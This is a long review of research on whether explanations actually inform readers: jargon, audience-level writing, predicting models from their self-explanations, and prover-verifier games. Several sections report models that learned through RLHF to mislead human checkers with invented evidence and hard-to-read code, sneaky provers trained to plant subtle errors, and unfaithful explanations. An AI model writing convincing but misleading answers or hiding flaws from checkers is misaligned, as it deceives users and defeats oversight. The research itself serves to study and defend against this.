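A judge that predicted people's ratings perfectly could still make explanations worse, because readers often misjudge how much they have understood. In Google's trial, simplified text made people significantly more confident in their answers in biology and literature/philosophy, the two subjects in which they did no better on average. Readers also found the task easier overall. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that higher confidence is a poor substitute for measuring comprehension.

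Familiarity can mislead readers in a similar way. In Guo and colleagues' study, participants who called themselves experts on a topic got the fewest questions right. They also spent less time on the task, so carelessness may explain part of their low scores.

The best experiments on how an explanation can create this feeling are about jargon. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. One used explanations of why some candy gives off sparks of light when crushed. A circular explanation contained little more than the statement that crushing candy can produce visible light. In another version, the crushing made "charged leptons collide" and released the light as electromagnetic waves. This was no more informative to someone who did not know what a lepton was.

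Adding jargon raised people's satisfaction with circular explanations from about 2.8 to 3.5. Satisfaction rose less when jargon replaced ordinary words, and people found those explanations harder to comprehend. Complete explanations, which set out each step from cause to effect, averaged 4.4 without jargon. Adding jargon didn't raise satisfaction with them, and replacing plain words with jargon made them less satisfying. Readers found them harder to comprehend in both cases.

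Cruz and Lombrozo think people notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the technical term fills it. People said that circular explanations had fewer gaps when they contained jargon, and this accounted for much of the rise in satisfaction. Made-up words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect, so people can't have been learning from the terms. Jargon made the source seem more expert in both circular and complete explanations but raised satisfaction only with the circular ones, so respect for experts can't fully explain the effect.

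These experiments measured ratings, not quiz scores, and suggest that the wording of a rating question matters a lot. When people rated how comprehensible an explanation was, they mostly marked jargon down or left their rating unchanged. Jargon could fool them when they rated how satisfying an explanation was, but only if the explanation was bad. The choices raters make for training on human preferences are probably closer to judgements of satisfaction. A model trained on such choices could learn to cover a missing step with a technical term, and a judge trained on them could learn to reward this. Cruz and Lombrozo raise a similar concern about language models, but did not test any.

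Readers can also strongly prefer a text that teaches them only slightly more. Those who compared Soós and colleagues' two sets of articles side by side preferred the trained model's articles 87 percent of the time, although these raised quiz scores by less than three points. Clarity was the main reason for only a quarter of the choices. Most people cited accuracy, which they could check against the abstract in front of them.

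Cruz and Lombrozo reduced the effect of jargon by asking people a follow-up question that only the complete explanation could answer, which made them less satisfied with circular explanations that contained jargon. Having people explain the phenomenon themselves had a similar effect, and it also lowered their ratings of how well they could explain it. Most of them left the jargon out of their own explanations. Their ratings of their own ability correlated significantly with how good other people found their explanations only after they had written them. Rozenblit and Keil's subjects had similarly become less confident about zippers and can openers after trying to explain them.

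This suggests that ratings for training a judge would be better if readers answered a question about the text before rating it. Their ratings would then be based partly on how well they found they could answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether a judge trained on such ratings predicts comprehension better.

### Writing for what the reader already knows

A model that writes for a specified reader has to predict what that reader will understand. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions by having GPT-4 answer questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" for adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school. People then read each explanation without knowing its intended audience and guessed which of the three it was for.

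People correctly guessed the intended level for only about half of GPT-4's explanations. Most of the explanations seemed to them to be at high-school level, regardless of the intended audience. For 40 of the questions, the researchers had also collected explanations for each level from web pages and research papers, and people matched 79 percent of these to the right level. The comparison favors the collected explanations a little, because the researchers had looked for texts that clearly suited each audience.

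GPT-4's explanations for graduates were nearly twice as long as those for people with an elementary education and used more uncommon words. On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, its explanations averaged 54 for elementary school, 46 for high school and 35 for graduate school. Even the explanations for elementary readers were well above elementary level. Three smaller open models had the same problem. GPT-4 therefore changed the difficulty in the right direction but by too little, as you would expect from a writer who can rank readers by knowledge but overestimates how much the least knowledgeable know.

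In a second study, people at each level of education judged explanations for themselves. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced something new and connected it to something the reader already knew. By this standard, the web explanations were informative about 20 percent more often than GPT-4's. People with graduate degrees in physics had the worst results, finding GPT-4's graduate-level version informative for only 19 percent of questions. These are readers' judgements, so they have the weakness that the jargon experiments exposed. GPT-4 is also an old model.

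The simplest version of a text isn't always the best. For *Know Your Audience*, August, Lo and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments, each giving about 200 people summaries of scientific papers at three levels of complexity. People who knew little about a topic generally had the best reading experience with the simplest summary. People who knew more, but weren't researchers, found all three about equally engaging but skipped more sections of the simplest one.

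They most often skipped the section on the study's limitations. A reader who skips it may end up more certain of a finding than the paper justifies, and a clarity rating for the summary wouldn't reveal the problem. In two of the experiments, the simple summaries also contained less information, so knowledgeable readers lost detail without gaining anything. In the third, language models wrote longer simple summaries that tried to explain the details instead of removing them, but knowledgeable readers still skipped more. August and colleagues did not quiz their readers, so they could not tell how much the skipping reduced comprehension.

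A reader's level of education is only a rough guide to what they know about leaves or lungs. More specific information about the reader seems to help. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026), models generally came closer to a particular learner's ratings when they had a profile of that learner and examples of earlier ratings, though they tended to overrate feedback that was very detailed or full of symbols. A teacher could give the model a pupil's answers to a short quiz taken before the lesson, which would be even more useful. The answers would be evidence of which steps the pupil can fill in alone, and a second quiz after the lesson would show whether the model had explained the others.

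## Do model explanations help people predict a model, or only persuade them?

A quiz about leaves or lungs tests whether readers learned the subject from an explanation. When a model explains its own answer, readers can also learn something about the model. For example, a doctor who reads why a model diagnosed heart disease will want to know how it would judge the next patient, especially one who differs only in age. The explanation has informed the doctor about the model if it improves such predictions, and has only persuaded the doctor if it raises confidence without improving them.

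### Testing an explanation with a related question

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested this with a method they call counterfactual simulatability. The counterfactuals are questions related to the one the model has explained. One of their examples has three steps:

1. GPT-4 answers yes to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" It explains that most people in Morocco are Muslim and seldom eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon.
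2. A reader sees the answer and the explanation, and infers how GPT-4 will answer a related question: is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca? The explanation implies yes.
3. The researchers ask GPT-4 the related question. It answers no, so the reader's inference was wrong.

The explanation is easy to follow and its background facts are correct, but it gives the reader the wrong idea of how GPT-4 handles questions about pork in Morocco.

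Chen and colleagues scored explanations on two measures. They left out any related question to which the explanation implied no answer.

precision = correct inferences ÷ all inferences

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

If a reader infers answers to five related questions and gets four right, precision is 0.8. If the similarity between pairs of those questions averages 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, generality is 1 minus that average, or 0.7. "Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to more varied questions. An explanation can have high generality and still mislead the reader about most of those questions, and the study found almost no correlation between generality and precision.

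GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their answers to questions from StrategyQA, a collection of yes/no questions that require combining several facts. Precision was about 77 percent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 percent for GPT-4, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nobody made predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. But their content did matter. When the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 percent.

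People also rated how plausible each explanation was, meaning how factually correct and coherent it seemed. Among four explanations of the same answer or question, plausibility had almost no correlation with precision (0.01), so the more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions of the model. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to please human raters may not make their explanations more predictive.

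The true correlation could be somewhat higher, because each precision score was based on only about six usable questions, and noisy scores pull a correlation towards zero. Plausibility is also not quite the same as clarity, but the BLT example shows how an explanation could be both plausible and clear and still mislead.

### People became more confident but hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison by collecting predictions with and without the explanation. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B answered StrategyQA questions and explained their answers. There were seven kinds of follow-up questions. Each of the three models wrote one kind freely, and the researchers made the other four by changing the original question in a fixed way.

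Twenty-eight student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models, then predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups on 50 questions. They had to guess yes or no every time.

| Kind of follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses a condition ("If there were a president instead of a king...") | 36% | 40% |
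| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Swaps a key word for a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Strengthens or weakens a word ("all" becomes "some") | 82% | 84% |
| **All** | **61%** | **63%** |

The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their accuracy rose by only two percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The explanations always came in the second round, so some of the extra confidence may come from seeing a question again.

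The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helps most when it states a rule that covers the follow-up question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and a reader used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a memorable detail that was irrelevant to the next answer. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, one volunteer predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that is persuasive but not diagnostic, and can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

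Follow-up questions that reversed a condition were the hardest. GPT-4 wrote that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, because they have the wrong shape and weight and because the game would probably damage them. The follow-up question was about Oscars modified to match the shape, size and weight of real pins. This change removes the first reason but leaves the risk of damage. The explanation doesn't indicate which reason matters more, so even a reader who understands it fully has to guess GPT-4's answer.

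### Could a model judge replace the readers?

Hong and Roth also had two models make the predictions, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Unlike the volunteers, these judges could decline to guess, and the study counted refusals as wrong answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4's explanations, averaged over all seven kinds of follow-up.

| | Made a guess | Correct, out of all questions | Correct, when guessing |
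|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% → 100% | 61% → 63% | 61% → 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% → 84% | 44% → 74% | 84% → 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% → 82% | 55% → 72% | 84% → 87% |

By the middle column, explanations helped the judges enormously. But much of that gain reflects a greater willingness to guess. Suppose each judge had flipped a coin whenever it declined. GPT-3.5 Turbo would then have gone from about 68 to 82 percent, and GPT-4.1 from about 72 to 81, which halves the gains. (A few of the published figures must be wrong, because they show more correct predictions than guesses, but leaving them out makes little difference.)

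The remaining gains of roughly 9 and 14 points are much larger than the two-point gain for people, although the judges answered a larger set of questions. One reason may be that explanations made the judges less likely to assume that the model would repeat its first answer. This effect was often strongest when that first answer was wrong.

The judges were also poor at matching individual people. The study reports that, on the questions the volunteers answered, the judge made the same prediction as the volunteer 60 percent of the time without explanations and 59 percent with them. Random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. The reported figures match the averages for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4.1, a stronger model, agreed with people 57 percent of the time both with and without explanations.

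Chen and colleagues had found much better agreement. On StrategyQA, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person, and 0.50 between two people. But their annotators had passed a qualifying exam. They worked out what an explanation logically implied and could answer that it implied nothing, whereas Hong and Roth's volunteers had to guess what a model would do.

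A model judge may therefore replace a careful annotator who checks what follows from a text, but these results don't support using one to replace ordinary readers. A developer who relied on either judge would conclude that GPT-4's explanations were very helpful, even though the people who read them had barely improved.

### Newer models explain themselves better, at least to other models

The explanations in both studies came from models that are now old. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. A model judged one case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted that model's answer to the second case, with and without the explanation.

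The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each explanation delivered, using the same formula as Soós and colleagues' normalised gain. The 18 models' explanations delivered between 11 and 37 percent of it. A model's own explanation also helped slightly more than explanations of the same answer by models from other families, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about their own decision-making that other models lack.

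Those are good results, but every predictor was a model. Hong and Roth's model judges gained far more from explanations than people did, so we can't assume that people would gain as much here.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading it. Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations met this definition. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle is short, coherent and easy to apply, but applying it to the second case gives the wrong prediction.

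### Longer explanations make people more confident

Readers also have to decide whether to believe an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and the participants mostly lacked the expertise to check them.

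People who read the models' ordinary explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have been more confident in the right one about 59 or 60 percent of the time. The models' internal probabilities would have been higher for the right one 75 to 78 percent of the time, so they contained useful information about likely mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

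A second experiment varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. Long ones had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. A third kind, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People were more confident after short explanations than after the bare answer, and most confident after long ones, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They would have picked the right answer 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, a difference small enough to be noise.

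For the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. With GPT-3.5's ordinary and varied explanations, they were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for GPT-3.5. If the explanations had exposed the model's mistakes, people should have been right more often than the model.

Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so people would probably be less overconfident in everyday use. The length effect doesn't depend on that choice, because they compared longer and shorter explanations of the same questions. As with the ratings in the film study, readers seem to treat length as a sign that the writer knows the subject.

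Changing the wording helped people's confidence track the truth more closely when the researchers looked only at cases where the expressed certainty matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. The model's estimate of whether it was right helped them, and this is separate from any estimate of whether they would understand it.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

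If people believe answers for poor reasons, training a model on their approval could teach it to supply those reasons. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a well-known early test of this idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models on two tasks, and had people check the models' answers from before and after the training.

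In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version of the training used a second model, trained on people's judgements of this task, to reward arguments that it predicted people would accept. Another version used a second model trained on general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. In the programming task, training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

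The checkers were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct decisions.

| Training | Checkers' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
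| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. When checking programs from the trained models, people spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

The misleading answers were convincing for different reasons in each task. In the reading task, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which revealed that something was wrong. The trained model kept its arguments consistent and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. In the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. People therefore relied on their own simple tests, which faulty programs often passed.

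Ordinary training probably would not do the same. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training had cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that gave the rewards never received the passages. The trained model therefore could not learn which answers were right, and could improve its reward only by sounding correct.

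They repeated the training for the general-preferences version with full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer increased while accuracy stagnated or fell. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, though the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The missing passages therefore explain why the original model learned so little, but they do not fully explain why it learned to mislead.

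The programming task had a similar problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, much like the pressure for brevity in Clark and colleagues' experiment.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the models for the other two versions. The checkers' error rates still show that they accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as part of the design, because real raters often can't check a long source either. The critics accept that training on human approval can in principle reward misleading text, but think the experiment exaggerates the effect.

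### Is this a fault of clarity?

A clear explanation can still leave its reader with a false belief. A reader of the explanation that simply added two successive discounts would learn a false rule about discounts, but a true one about the model. GPT-5.2's explanation of the driving dilemma contains no false claims about cars or arithmetic, but a reader who follows it will learn a false rule about GPT-5.2. A model could correctly rate either explanation 5 out of 5 for clarity, but that rating would not be evidence that the reader will end up with a true belief.

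One reply is that the faults in these explanations are separate from their clarity. The discount explanation is inaccurate, and GPT-5.2's is unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. If people understand a text, a model that predicted they would has judged its clarity correctly. On this view, anyone who also wants to know whether the text is true or faithful should test that separately.

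This seems right for those two cases, and it matters because the faults need different fixes. Simplifying the wording of GPT-5.2's principle would only mislead more people.

However, failed predictions don't always show that an explanation was unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness suit models' self-explanations poorly, partly because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. No explanation could make such a model fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated that someone who always knew a model's most likely answer would have achieved 78 percent of the possible improvement for Qwen3 32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The models' explanations achieved about 35 percent each, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

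The reply is less convincing for the Oscars example. GPT-4 gave two reasons but didn't indicate whether either would have been enough alone, as a clearer explanation would have. So people sometimes fail to predict a model because its explanation is unclear. Readers' ratings are unlikely to reveal this, because the gap appears only when someone tries to apply the explanation to a new case.

Clear writing can also help readers discover that an answer is wrong. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, a model wrote faulty programs both before and after training. The earlier program put its main check in a named function, where people could easily find the mistake. The later one used nested loops that made its logic hard to follow, and it passed every test people wrote for it even though it was further from correct. A model that judges only whether readers will feel they understand its text would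 miss this difference. It would also have to judge whether they could find a mistake, which is what researchers measure when people check mathematics solutions.

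## Can training against a weaker model make solutions easier for people to check?

A developer who wants a model to write solutions in which people can spot mistakes could have people check every solution during training. That would be slow and expensive, and Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests that it could also teach the model to hide its mistakes. A much smaller model could do the checking instead, if the developer kept retraining it to catch new ways of hiding mistakes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), then tested whether people could check the solutions more easily.

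### A prover that nobody can trust

The idea comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which borrowed it from the theory of proofs in computer science. A weak model, the verifier, has to answer a yes/no question correctly. A stronger model, the prover, sends it a message and earns a reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even when the correct answer is no. The verifier should therefore learn to rely only on messages it can check.

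One of their tasks used 10-by-10 grids of red and blue squares, each containing a plus sign. The verifier had to determine whether the plus was blue but could see only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover for a position to check. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. If there wasn't, it sent the position of the most convincing patch, and the verifier rejected it. The researchers then froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover to fool it, with almost no success. But a verifier trained with a prover that always supported the right answer could be fooled every time.

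Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the question. The game reliably leads to honest checking only when the verifier commits to a strategy first and sees the question afterwards, because it then needs a rule that will hold up against anything the prover sends. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would use any information against it. If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can simply choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right.

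The provers in these experiments sent coordinates and symbols, not sentences, and no people read them.

### Completeness and soundness

In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the prover writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and the verifier estimates whether the answer is correct. The prover is a single model that plays two roles, with different instructions for each. In the helpful role, it should write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role, an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts anyway.

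Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. Completeness means the helpful prover always solves the problem correctly and the verifier always accepts its solution. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Neither condition is very useful alone, since a verifier that rejected everything would be sound.

They prove that a prover and verifier meet both conditions exactly when they are at an equilibrium of the game, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy. The verifier chooses first, knowing that the prover will respond as well as it can. The proof makes several assumptions:

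- The prover can learn to give any solution to any problem, and always gives the same solution to the same problem.
- Every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.
- A solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't.
- Among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing ones earn more.

If the verifier accepted even one incorrect solution, the sneaky prover could increase its reward by writing it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. The same would be true if the helpful prover got a problem wrong, because it could increase its reward by switching to a correct solution, or if the verifier rejected a correct solution, because it would lose some of its own reward for accuracy.

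Real language models don't meet these assumptions. They give different answers on different attempts, they can't learn every possible strategy, and training may never reach an equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues therefore relaxed the goal to a helpful prover that is usually right and a verifier that resists the attacks they tried.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that solutions will be readable. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would be complete and sound however the solutions were written, because it could compare their answers with its own. The prover has an incentive to explain its work only if the verifier needs the explanation.

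### The training rounds

The models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Both models had already been lightly trained on mathematics, including proofs and derivations written by people. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and from about 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. The prover trained on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half.

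Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions by the starting prover and by the provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned, through reinforcement learning, to write solutions that scored well with the new verifier. It played the helpful role half the time and the sneaky role half the time.

Each new round began with both models in their original state. Only the collection of solutions carried over, so each new verifier trained on the tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers.

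The verifier's score for a solution can be any number. It learned these scores from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, using the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A is the correct one = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, this gives a 73 percent chance that A is the correct one, and a two-point lead gives 88 percent. Since only differences matter here, the prover's reward compares each solution with the prover's other attempts at the same problem. The training program subtracts the average score of those attempts to get a centred score, and then calculates:

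reward = c × r × (centred score) if the centred score is above 0, and −1 otherwise

Here c is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and r is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5.

| Solution | Score | Centred score | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
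| Correct | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Either | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

This reward deliberately breaks one of the theorem's assumptions by putting being convincing ahead of being correct. Even if the third solution is correct, the helpful prover gets −1 for it, which is worse than the −0.5 it gets for the incorrect second one.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. The helpful prover earned the verifier's score for a correct solution and −2 for an incorrect one, while the sneaky prover earned the verifier's score for an incorrect solution and −2 for a correct one. This reward is closer to the theorem, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly developed such different styles that the verifier could learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of checking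 the mathematics. With the original reward, a very small model could tell the provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than guessing in the last round. With the correctness-first reward, the provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover without a verifier, rewarding only correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Clark and colleagues' small model had also drifted unpredictably when only correctness counted. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports a small drop in legibility after Qwen3-14B was trained only for correctness, although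 legibility was scored by a model rather than by people.

In the main human study, 75 contractors checked solutions by the starting model, the correctness-only model at two stages of training, and the helpful prover after each round. They saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and had 45 seconds for each. They had to judge the whole solution, not just the answer, without a calculator or scratch paper, and got no feedback on whether they were right. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and report 15,983 judgements.

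OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people took longer to check solutions from the model trained only for correctness than those from the starting model, and made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the correctness-only model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

People checked the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately with each round. By the end, they could check them as well as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems. Its accuracy gain was about half that of a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 percent and the correctness-only model's at 80 percent. The 20-point difference is the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by training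 a model to be legible as well as correct.

The game let the model get better at mathematics without making its solutions harder to check, but it did not make them easier to check than they had been at the start. Matching the starting model on ease of checking is still a respectable result, because that model had learned from derivations written by people.

The 45-second limit probably made the correctness-only solutions look worse than they would have to readers with more time. These solutions were longer, and the contractors had instructions to guess if they ran out of time, so some errors may have occurred only because people hadn't finished reading. But the time limit can't explain all the errors, because the solutions from late in training were barely intelligible however long someone spent on them.

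The choice of problems may also have favoured the less accurate models. The researchers needed both a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, so in each round they dropped the roughly one third of problems that had only one kind. A highly accurate model rarely fails on easy problems, so dropping these may have left harder ones for the people checking its work.

### Three results from a flawed pilot

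The sneaky prover's mistakes became more subtle with training. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. After one round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna was 9 but wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. After three rounds, its arithmetic was right, but it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 to get Shawna's age, so its answer for the father was 75.

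GPT-4's ratings of short portions of the sneaky solutions are consistent with this. Over the rounds, the average portion became more valid while the worst portion of each solution stayed very poor, because the prover had learned to put one flaw in an otherwise sound text.

Whether people also found these flaws harder to spot is much less certain. That result comes from an earlier pilot with only 10 contractors, which Kirchner and colleagues themselves call potentially flawed. The same pilot is the only source for two other findings about people:

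- When the verifier was as large as the prover, people had trouble checking the helpful prover's solutions.
- When the reward was the verifier's score alone, whether or not the solution was correct, people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds.

The pilot's contractors had one minute to check each solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their results in later rounds. Fatigue could explain why they did worse on the later sneaky solutions, but practice can't, because it should have made later solutions easier to check. The paper's abstract still reports the decline on sneaky solutions alongside the improvement on helpful ones, as though the evidence for both were equally good.

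The main study used only the helpful prover's honest mistakes, so it measured whether people can catch errors that nobody tried to hide. Checkability also requires soundness, which means that people reject solutions written to deceive them. If the pilot's result holds, the training made people better at checking honest work but also produced a sneaky prover that they found harder to catch. A developer would release only the helpful version, but a model that had learned to deceive for some other reason might write more like the sneaky one.

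A more certain result for training on convincingness alone would also be useful, because ordinary training on human preferences similarly rewards a high score from a second model. If retraining that second model each round is not enough to help people, the benefit may come from the separate helpful and sneaky roles or from the reward for correctness.

### How weak should the verifier be?

The game worked only when the verifier was much weaker than the prover, but not too weak.

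| Verifier's training compute, compared with the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Unstable training, weak provers and poor legibility |
| From a thousandth to about a sixtieth | Similar, successful training dynamics throughout the range |
| Equal | Accurate provers, poor legibility, and a verifier that did not become harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, the prover learned to write nonsense. Its solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with repeated statements that it would define some useful concepts, and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this limited may be unable to check mathematics at all, in which case the prover can only exploit the verifier's quirks.

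Kirchner and colleagues think an equal-sized verifier fails because a prover so similar to it can easily predict its mistakes. Another possible reason is the gap in the theorem, since a verifier that can solve grade-school problems by itself has little need for a clear solution. The researchers also say they may not have found the best training settings for the very small and very large verifiers.

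Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers tested this by training new provers only to be sneaky, using three different rewards. After one round of the game, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three attacks still worked until round 4 against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. The main human study used only the smaller verifier, so it can't show whether making a verifier harder to fool also makes solutions easier for people to check.

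### Checking a solution is not the same as understanding it

The contractors were tested on spotting errors, and a person can understand a solution perfectly and still miss an error in it. One sneaky solution works out how two flatmates should split the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, when a gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. Its plan is sensible and plainly worded, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it buys four gallons instead of three and charges each flatmate $100 instead of $75. Someone without a calculator could follow every step and miss the mistake.

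People can also pass such a test without learning anything from the explanation, if they can solve the problem themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged whether a model's answers to competition-level problems were correct. They were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9 percent when they also saw the model's working. With about 150 judgements of each kind, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the working helped. Kirchner and colleagues made no such comparison, so we don't know how well their contractors would have done with the answers alone.

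Most adults can already do grade-school mathematics, so the contractors probably had little to learn from an explanation. A pupil who has never seen a percentage needs a solution to teach the method, and a solution that is quick to check may not do that. Nobody tested the contractors' comprehension by giving them a new problem of the same type afterwards.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that checkability doesn't capture everything people mean by legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that other researchers use the same word for whether a person can read and follow a reasoning trace. (The next section covers other tests that use weaker models as readers.)

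The method also needs problems with known answers, because otherwise the developer can't tell which solutions should convince the verifier and which should fool it. It therefore suits mathematics and code better than an explanation of why leaves change colour. Training on mathematics might lead a model to explain other subjects more clearly, but Kirchner and colleagues used only one dataset and did not test this.

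In their game, the prover sends a single message and the verifier can't reply, whereas a pupil can ask what a step means. The researchers suggest allowing a longer exchange. *Neural Interactive Proofs* develops several other forms of the game and tests them with language models on checking code.

### Separating the solver from the explainer

A legibility tax gives developers a reason not to use the method. Jan Leike, one of Kirchner's co-authors, had made this point about safety methods in general in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). He called any loss of ability that such a method causes a "performance tax."

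Some of the loss in accuracy may arise because the helpful prover works out the answer and explains it in the same text, so pressure to write simply also restricts how it can reason. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to find the answer and another to rewrite that model's working so people can read it. They thought this might also be safer, because training a model's reasoning trace to look good could teach it to hide its intentions.

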